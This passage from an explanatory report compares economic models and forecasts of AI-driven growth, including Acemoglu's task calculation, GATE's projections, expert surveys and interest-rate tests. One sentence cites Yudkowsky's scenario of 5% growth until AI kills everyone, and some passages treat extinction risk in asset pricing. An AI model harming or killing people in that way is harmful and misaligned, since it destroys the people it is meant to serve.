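| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | open-ended | Total output | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | grows 2% a year |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI | 5 or 20 years to full automation | Total output | all tasks | grows 18% a year in the long run |
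| Restrepo | long run | Total output | all work essential to growth | grows as fast as compute |
| GATE, default | from 2025 | GWP | 30% of tasks | grows over 20% a year |
| GATE, all add-ons | from 2025 | GWP | 40% of tasks | grows 12% a year |

The first five rows give additions to ordinary growth, and the rest give total growth. Adding 2 or 3 percentage points to the first five makes them comparable with the rest, but the gap is still very large.

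Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, gets a number close to the OECD's with a different method, extrapolating from recent investment in software and data. His central estimate, according to a lecture announcement from MS2Discovery, is that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point to annual labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

### Acemoglu's calculation

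Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting. If one part of the economy becomes slightly more productive, total productivity rises by the size of the improvement multiplied by that part's share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel set out the four numbers he needs:

1. Tasks that AI could affect make up 19.9% of GDP, according to a study of language models.
2. Using AI would be profitable for 23% of those tasks. This figure comes from a study of computer vision at current costs.
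3. On those tasks, AI saves 27% of labour costs, the average from two studies of people using AI tools at work.
4. Labour accounts for 57% of the value of the affected tasks.

The gain over ten years is then:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

That is 0.07 points a year over the decade. The first two numbers multiply to 4.6%, the share of the economy that AI changes.

Aghion and Bunel dispute three of Acemoglu's inputs. They use 60% for the exposed share, from a study of the abilities that jobs require. They raise the profitable share to 50%, because Acemoglu's 23% is based on AI getting no cheaper for ten years, while computing costs have recently fallen by about 22% a year. They also add a third study, of programmers, which raises the average saving to 40%.

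The table repeats the calculation with their numbers and then goes beyond them. The last two rows are extrapolations that neither paper makes.

| Inputs | Exposed | Profitable | Labour cost saved | Gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Acemoglu, with cheaper AI only | 19.9% | 50% | 27% | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| Acemoglu, with wider exposure only | 60% | 23% | 27% | 2.1% | 0.21 |
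| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% | 0.68 |
| Aghion and Bunel, highest values | 68% | 80% | 40% | 12.4% | 1.24 |
| Nearly all work, large savings | 90% | 90% | 80% | 37% | 3.7 |
| All work, at no cost | 100% | 100% | 100% | 57% | 5.7 |

Raising the cost saving alone would give 0.10 points. On a logarithmic scale, exposure explains about half of the tenfold gap between the two estimates, profitability about a third and the cost saving about a sixth. All three are claims about how good and how cheap AI will be. Aghion and Bunel's 60% for exposure is the least well supported, since the other studies they cite, which looked at tasks directly, both gave just under 20%.

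The last row gives the formula's upper limit. If AI did all human work at no cost, productivity would rise by 57% in ten years, or 4.6% a year compounded, so no choice of inputs can produce explosive growth.

The answers differ partly because the formula is an approximation for small changes. Suppose AI makes people ten times as productive at half of all tasks, cutting the labour cost of those tasks by 90%. The formula gives a gain of 26%. A CES function with GATE's ρ gives 67% if the labour share stays at 57% and people can change tasks. With σ at 0.3, it still gives 52%. For Acemoglu's own inputs, the CES function gives 0.8% and the formula gives 0.7%, so the formula is a good approximation for the AI he describes but misleading for much more capable AI.

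### Capital that can do the work

The formula also holds capital fixed. If companies respond to higher productivity by building more machines, as they normally do, Acemoglu's 0.7% gain in TFP becomes a gain of about 1.1% in GDP (with capital earning 35% of income). The added capital makes a small difference here, but it becomes the main effect when machines can do people's work.

Korinek and Suh's model shows why the answers differ. It ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and the amount machines can handle rises steadily over time. On any task within that limit, one unit of capital does as much as one worker. The simulations start with 61% of tasks automated, 4.6 units of capital per worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5. Output per worker is then about 2.1 units a year, so a machine that matches a worker costs roughly half of what a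 worker produces in a year.

Automation and capital can be changed separately in Korinek and Suh's equations. The first two rows below follow from their production function and starting values, but they do not report these results themselves.

| Change | Total gain in output | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Automate every task, keep capital as it is | 31% | 2.7% if spread over ten years |
| Keep automation at 61%, add unlimited capital | 52% | 4.3% if spread over ten years |
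| Automate every task and let capital grow | no limit | 18% in the long run |

Automation without new machines adds little growth because the existing machines have to be spread over more tasks, and new machines without automation add little because the remaining human tasks hold output back. Separately, the two changes add up to about 7% a year for a decade, so more than half of the 18% comes from their happening together. This interaction is the largest difference between models with low growth estimates and those with high ones.

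Automation need not be quite complete for this to work. If people still did 1% of tasks, an extra machine would be as productive as under full automation until the economy had 99 units of capital per worker, more than 20 times the starting amount. If people did 10% of tasks, this would hold only up to 9 units, double the starting amount.

The 18% also depends on saving. In the long run, Korinek and Suh's economy grows at s × A − δ, the rate that Aghion and colleagues give for full automation when general technology does not improve. Here s is the share of output saved, A is 0.5 and δ is 10%. Growth of 18% requires households to save 56% of output, which they choose to do in the model because the return is so high. If they saved 27%, as the world does now, growth would be 3.5%. An economist who accepts that AI will do every task could therefore still expect ordinary growth if they doubt that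 people would save so much or that machines would be so cheap. GATE's planner is similarly eager to invest, which is why its $25 trillion budget matters for the growth that follows.

Korinek and Suh also model a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, which investment cannot increase. With this limit, growth eventually stops.

### Research and the supply of compute

Restrepo assumes AI at least as capable as Korinek and Suh's but concludes that growth need not explode. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work such as hospitality or live performance, which need not. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. Output is then proportional to total compute, counting human workers as the compute needed to replace them, so the economy grows at the same rate as compute.

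That could still be very fast. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. If compute kept growing at that pace after AGI, output would also grow 29% a year, just under the threshold for explosive growth. But past growth in compute started from a tiny share of the economy, and the same pace might be much harder to sustain once compute produced nearly everything.

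AI can also do science in his model. Growth becomes:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At an illustrative β of 2, research makes growth one and a half times as fast, and compute growing at 29% a year would give output growth of about 47%. At a β of 1, research doubles the growth rate. So with the supply of compute given, a feedback into research accounts for a factor of about two or less, far smaller than the gap in the table.

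Restrepo's economy avoids a singularity because he takes the growth of compute as given, so higher output never leads to more chips. If a constant share of output were instead spent on compute at a constant price, his equations would make output proportional to Q^(1+1/β), where Q is the stock of compute. The growth rate of Q would then be proportional to Q^(1/β), so it would rise as the stock grew. With β at 2 and compute initially growing at 20% a year, output would become infinite after ten years. Restrepo does not consider this case, and chip makers would hit limits long before then. But it shows that his result depends on his assumption about investment, since the equations for research are the same in both cases.

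Acemoglu's formula leaves out research. Aghion and Bunel also leave it out, and they say their estimate may be a lower bound for that reason. They expect AI's effect on the production of goods and services to end once everyone has adopted it, while its effect on the discovery of ideas would raise growth permanently. They did not estimate the permanent effect.

### Ten years or forty

Measuring growth over ten years rather than a longer period raises the annual average in some models and lowers it in others. Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% gain happens once, so averaging it over thirty years instead of ten would cut it from 0.68 to 0.23 percentage points a year. In Korinek and Suh's slower AGI scenario, a longer period raises the average because full automation takes 20 years.

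In Korinek and Suh's scenario, machines could do about 80% of tasks after ten years, the halfway point. Their equations imply that output would have grown by between 2.7% a year, if nobody built any new capital, and 13% a year, if companies adjusted their capital instantly. The 18% growth comes later, so a ten-year forecast could give a modest number even if its author shared their view of where AI is heading. The forecast horizon cannot explain the gap with GATE, whose default run has growth of 23% in its third year.

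Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think the choice of time frame is one of the main things that divides people who expect AI to transform society from those who do not. They also point to assumptions about how technology develops over the long run, and argue that these are beliefs about history that technical knowledge of AI cannot settle. Their argument fits the choice of time frame well, but it fits the models' other choices less well, because economists can measure how much people save, what a robot costs and how much labour AI saves on a task.

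### What economists and forecasters expect

A model's author has to commit to a whole set of assumptions at once, while a survey can ask about AI's abilities and about growth separately. From October 2025 to February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran such a survey with economists from the Chicago Fed and three universities. According to beSpacific's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the survey covered 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy research, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public.

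*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that the median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The respondents did not think AI would stall. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper reports that economists gave a 47% probability to moderate progress by 2030, with AI able to run semi-autonomous research laboratories, and 14% to rapid progress, which leaves 39% for slow progress.

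In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The survey asked respondents to suppose that this happens and then forecast growth. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives these medians:

| | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts, rapid progress | 3.7% | 5.3% |

Economists who became certain of rapid AI progress would raise their 2030 growth forecast only from about 2.5% to 3.3%, which is below the postwar boom's average of about 4%. GATE's 20% is almost 17 points higher. On these figures, doubts about AI's abilities explain about a twentieth of the gap between 2.5% and 20%, and beliefs about the effect of capable AI on output explain the rest. The comparison is rough, because GATE covers the whole world and the rapid-progress scenario stops short of full automation. But even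 AI experts who assumed rapid progress and forecast twenty years further ahead expected barely a quarter of GATE's rate.

Acemoglu disagrees with Aghion and Bunel about how much work AI can do and how cheaply, while the surveyed economists differ from GATE mainly on what follows when AI can do most things.

Growth forecasts are also a poor guide to how powerful someone thinks AI will be. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares scenarios from several writers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to surpass people in every way, has said his main scenario is 5% growth until AI kills everyone.

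The survey's other answers suggest that the economists pictured AI as a very good technology that makes workers more productive, in an economy where most of those workers still have jobs. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast for 2050 had TFP growing at 2.5% a year and 55% of adults still in the labour force, down from 62.6% in 2025 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). These numbers fit an ordinary growth model. If capital earns 35% of income and grows in step with output, TFP growth of 2.5% gives output growth of about 3.8%. The shrinking workforce takes off about 0.3 points, leaving 3.5%, which matches the economists' own forecast. In GATE, and in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, AI adds to the workforce itself, and companies can buy as much of it as they can afford.

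## Have any of the predictions been checked against events?

GATE's growth projections and the economists' forecasts differ so much that events should eventually rule out one or the other. Modellers can test a simulation by hindcasting, which means starting it at a past date and checking whether it reproduces what happened next. They can also compare its projections with later data, or with market prices, which reflect what investors expect.

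GATE's two built-in checks test only whether the program has solved its equations correctly, so a simulation could pass both and still describe the economy wrongly. One check solves the problem again with far fewer free choices, and if this simpler plan gives people more welfare, the main solution must be wrong. The other changes how the program values very high consumption, which can expose numerical errors.

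### Reproducing the past

*GATE* lists comparisons of models' past performance among the work that researchers have neglected. Such comparisons need care because GATE is built to match some facts. Its developers set the level of general technology so that the model's output in 2025 equals the real figure, and chose the scaling constants in the research equations to match the current growth of chip and software efficiency. Davidson estimated the returns to chip research from data for 2006 to 2022, so his model should reproduce chip progress in those years fairly well even if it predicts the future poorly.

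GATE would underestimate world growth in a simple hindcast. Training runs in 2010 were far too small to automate new tasks in the model, so the automated share of tasks would stay at 10%. The model holds general technology constant and assumes the workforce grows by 0.25% a year, and the world's saving rate of 27% is only just enough to replace worn-out capital. Output would therefore grow by about 0.2% a year, compared with actual growth of about 3%.

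The developers could add the missing growth by hand, which would fix the hindcast but would not test anything about AI. Properly testing the automation equations requires data from a period in which AI took over a large share of tasks, and no such period has occurred yet.

### World growth

GATE's default projection of 23% growth in 2027 can't be compared with official statistics until 2028. World output would have to rise by about $27 trillion in one year, compared with about $3.5 trillion at the usual 3%. In Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin both put the chance of growth that fast at around one in 1,000. Benzell pointed out that the 23% is an average over the whole world, including people who mine ore by hand.

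Benzell then considered how growth could get near 20%. If AI that could do all non-physical work arrived tomorrow, and such work made up a quarter of the total, companies would have to automate all of it almost at once. The gain is larger in GATE's production function, where unlimited AI on a quarter of tasks raises output by 33% at the default elasticity, even if nobody changes jobs. With an elasticity (σ) of 0.3 the gain is only 8%, so Benzell's pessimism about 2027 depends partly on how much he expects the other tasks to limit output.

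### Training runs and automation

GATE's largest training run starts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025. If runs have since grown fivefold a year, in line with the recent trend, and software has improved threefold a year, the largest will reach about 10^28 effective FLOP by the end of 2026. New automation in GATE begins at about 10^30.5 effective FLOP, counting the gain from extra inference, which can be equivalent to up to 316 times as much training. With the full gain, the trend reaches that threshold almost exactly at the end of 2026.

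The starting value may be too low. Benzell said in the episode that current runs were on the order of 10^27 FLOP, 20 times GATE's figure, though he gave no source. If the same trend started from his figure, AI would be able to do about a quarter of all tasks by the end of 2026.

Real automation in 2026 is hard to compare with either result. About a quarter of American firms use AI, but Potlogea and Ho count a task as automated when AI can do it, even if nobody uses AI for it, and no statistical agency measures the share of tasks AI can do. GATE's tasks also cover the whole economy, including physical work. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so AI that could do all of the world's programming would raise the automated share only from 10% to roughly 12%. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the starting share, for which the developers allow anything from 5% to 20%.

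Only much broader AI ability would clearly contradict GATE. If AI could do 30% of all tasks while the largest training run was still near 10^28 effective FLOP, GATE's curve would be wrong, or at least its thresholds would be too high.

### What a miss would show

The growth projection assumes that the world invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, which it did not. Slow growth in 2027 would therefore show that the full projection was wrong, but not whether the planner invests far more than any real economy would or the equations exaggerate what the investment achieves.

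A fairer test replaces the planner's choices with actual spending. *GATE* suggests something similar, calibrating the model to match current compute spending. As a rough version, take the four largest technology companies' investment, at least about $370 billion in 2025 and about $730 billion in 2026, and put it through GATE's cost formula. The stock of chips grows about fivefold in two years. With GATE's own rate of software progress, effective compute grows about 15-fold. The rest depends on how much of that compute goes into the largest training run:

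| Share of compute in the largest run | Size of the run by the end of 2026 (effective FLOP) | Tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 × 10^28 | 10% |
| 30% | 3.3 × 10^28 | 17% |
| 50% | 5.5 × 10^28 | 20% |

Davidson's model caps the share at about 10%. At that share, GATE's equations with real spending give a training run close to the trend, and new automation has barely begun. The agreement with the trend is partly luck, because this calculation uses slower software progress and counts some spending unrelated to AI. Still, ordinary growth up to late 2026 is compatible with GATE's equations, though not with its planner.

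GATE fits the evidence less well in the 30% case. AI could do 17% of tasks, but the newly automatable ones would need so much extra inference that the remaining chips could run only about 200 million digital workers to do them. That is about 5% of the human workforce, enough to raise output by 3 or 4%. That gain would roughly double a normal year's growth, but nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on their firms' productivity.

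### A dated projection from the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's median date for full automation is 2043, and in his simulations the world economy still grows at about 3% a year ten years before that. Normal growth in 2026 therefore fits both his model and its critics' expectations, and growth figures will not distinguish between them until the 2030s. His earliest milestone is not a much better test. AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks by about September 2027 in only one run in ten, so missing that date would still be consistent with the other 90% of runs.

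The inputs to AI are easier to check, and they have grown faster than Davidson's model predicted. He started from a market for AI chips of about $20 billion in 2022. Even if spending had immediately grown at his faster rate, which applies once companies and governments recognise AI's value, it would reach only about $48 billion in 2026. GATE already puts it at $200 billion for 2024.

The largest training runs have also grown faster than Davidson assumed. At his faster spending rate and usual pace of chip improvement, the largest run grows about 3.3-fold a year. From PaLM in April 2022 to Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it grew about 20-fold, compared with about sevenfold at his rates. A reader who corrects these inputs but keeps the training requirement, which remains untested, should move Davidson's dates earlier.

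### Interest rates as a test

Market prices might reflect what investors expect from AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would already be high if investors expected transformative AI in the next few decades. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders require a higher rate to give up spending today.

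The standard formula for this rate is the one that sets the return GATE's planner requires: the discount rate plus η times the growth of consumption per person. With a discount rate of 1% and GATE's η of 1.45, consumption growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3.9%, and growth of 30% gives 44.5%. (GATE's default discount rate of 5% would give about 8% even for ordinary growth, which is well above what governments pay. The formula is more useful for changes in interest rates than for their level.)

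In standard theory, fear of extinction raises interest rates, just as the hope of becoming rich does. A lender who may not live to collect the repayment wants a higher rate, or prefers to spend the money. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) explains that a forecaster can therefore use market prices without first deciding whether AI will go well.

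In their original post, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. Either investors had good reason to think that transformative AI was unlikely in that time, or markets were badly underestimating its likelihood. The data cannot show which is true, because prices reflect what investors believe, and investors as a group can be wrong.

Uncertainty also weakens the test, and by more than the simple formula suggests. Suppose investors think there is some probability that growth stays at 2% for ten years and then jumps to 30% for twenty. Otherwise it stays at 2% throughout. A 30-year bond pays the same amount either way, but after an explosion its owner is so rich that the payment is worth almost nothing to them. The bond's price therefore falls by roughly the probability of an explosion, spread over 30 years of interest:

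| Probability of explosive growth | Increase in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |
| 100% | 27 |

The same arithmetic applies to extinction, except for the last row. Low long-term rates are strong evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth within 30 years, but weak evidence that they think it impossible, because many ordinary events move interest rates by 0.4 points. GATE's default path is an extreme case, since investors who believed in it would demand returns of more than 30% a year almost immediately.

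Some economists doubt that the theory gets the direction of the effect on interest rates right. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth means more of the same goods, another dollar in 2050 is worth little to someone already rich. But if it means goods that do not exist today, such as a treatment that adds 20 healthy years, people might save more to afford them, and rates would rise less or even fall. It is also unclear whether people who fear extinction would borrow and spend, because they would have to repay the loan if they survived, and a cautious person may prefer to plan for that.

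Benzell raised a related problem with GATE's single household. Full automation would move income from workers to the owners of capital. If the owners save more of it than workers would have, the extra saving should push interest rates down.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, reaches the opposite result through a different mechanism. In his model, households that are richer when transformative AI arrives control more AI labour afterwards, so they compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. They accept a lower productive return on capital because wealth also brings them a larger share of AI labour. Interest rates still rise, to 10–16% a year in his baseline cases, compared with about 3% without the competition. If Maresca is right, low rates are even stronger evidence that investors do not expect transformative AI soon. His result assumes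 that wealth determines who controls AI, and investors may not share that assumption.

### Arbitrary inputs

GATE is presented as an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics for models that join a scientific process to the economy. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, criticized the climate models in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013). His answer was "very little". He argued that modellers choose some inputs arbitrarily, such as the discount rate, and that these choices hugely affect the results. He also thought that the equations linking warming to economic damage had no basis in theory or data, and that the models were no use for assessing catastrophe. The output therefore looks far more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies.

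Much of this applies to GATE. Its counterpart to the damage equation is the curve that converts compute into automated tasks, which Fradkin described as "kind of made up". The developers chose straight lines on a logarithmic scale for convenience and say the model would work with any other function. Halfway across the FLOP gap, AI does 55% of tasks if the line is straight, but about 33% if the curve has the same endpoints and rises with the square of the distance. With unlimited AI on those tasks and free movement of workers, output would be 3.1 times its starting level in the first case and 1.6 times in the second. Nobody has data that favours either curve.

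The discount rate has a similar role in both kinds of model. Benzell complained that GATE's household and its preferences mainly serve to determine how much the world saves, and do so confusingly. A year before the episode, he had asked one of the developers to let users set the saving rate themselves. This would also make it easier to run the model with actual investment.

Pindyck's criticism applies less strongly to GATE. American regulators used climate models to put a price on a tonne of carbon, so false precision had direct consequences, whereas Epoch AI tells users not to rely on GATE's exact figures. GATE's predictions can also be checked much sooner than predictions of damage from warming late this century. But GATE is no more informative about catastrophe than the models Pindyck criticised. It leaves out extinction risk, so its planner never takes that risk into account.

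Benzell and Fradkin also thought it absurd that GATE uses one elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, since nobody knows how to estimate the elasticity between trimming hedges and driving a bus. Benzell recommended a low value, because the few tasks that are hard to replace hold the economy back. Both noted that GATE leaves out AI's ability to improve work that machines already do, such as controlling the heating in a warehouse. Benzell wanted to divide training compute by five because rival laboratories duplicate each other's work, but he conceded that this might delay automation by only about a year.

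One of his complaints is directly about testing. Even with the most pessimistic training requirement the website allows, he got 10% growth in 2030. If every available setting produces acceleration, a prediction of acceleration gives no information. The complaint is a little unfair to GATE, because the uncertainty add-on lets users cap the share of tasks AI can ever do. A low enough cap should prevent a takeoff, though users have to know to look there.

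Benzell was initially 90% confident that a model like GATE would be useful for planning, but he concluded that it was not yet a practical tool. Both hosts valued it for connecting economists and technologists, who can now argue about the same equations.

### Adding obstacles until the answer looks right

Potlogea and Ho say that GATE's developers introduced the three add-ons to "tame" the default growth but kept them optional because they worried about forcing the model to give the expected answer.

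If a modeller adds obstacles until growth in 2027 falls to 3%, the model's agreement with ordinary growth is not evidence that it is right, because the modeller adjusted it to match that expectation. The same applies to investment. A larger research wedge, more doubtful investors or steeper costs for new chips could each bring the planner's spending closer to the real figure, but each would imply a different future, so matching that figure cannot show which obstacle is real.

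The version with fewer obstacles is not necessarily more neutral. Leaving out adoption delays means assuming they are zero, which is less realistic than most alternatives. Modellers can avoid the circularity by estimating the size of each obstacle from separate evidence, such as surveys of AI adoption or the time it takes to build a power station, before they look at its effect on growth.

Potlogea and Ho are also somewhat reassured that critics attack GATE from both sides, some for ignoring robots and slow adoption and others for ignoring a software explosion. But these omissions need not cancel out. Slow adoption could reduce growth for twenty years while a software explosion raised it within two, so an average of the two paths would describe neither.
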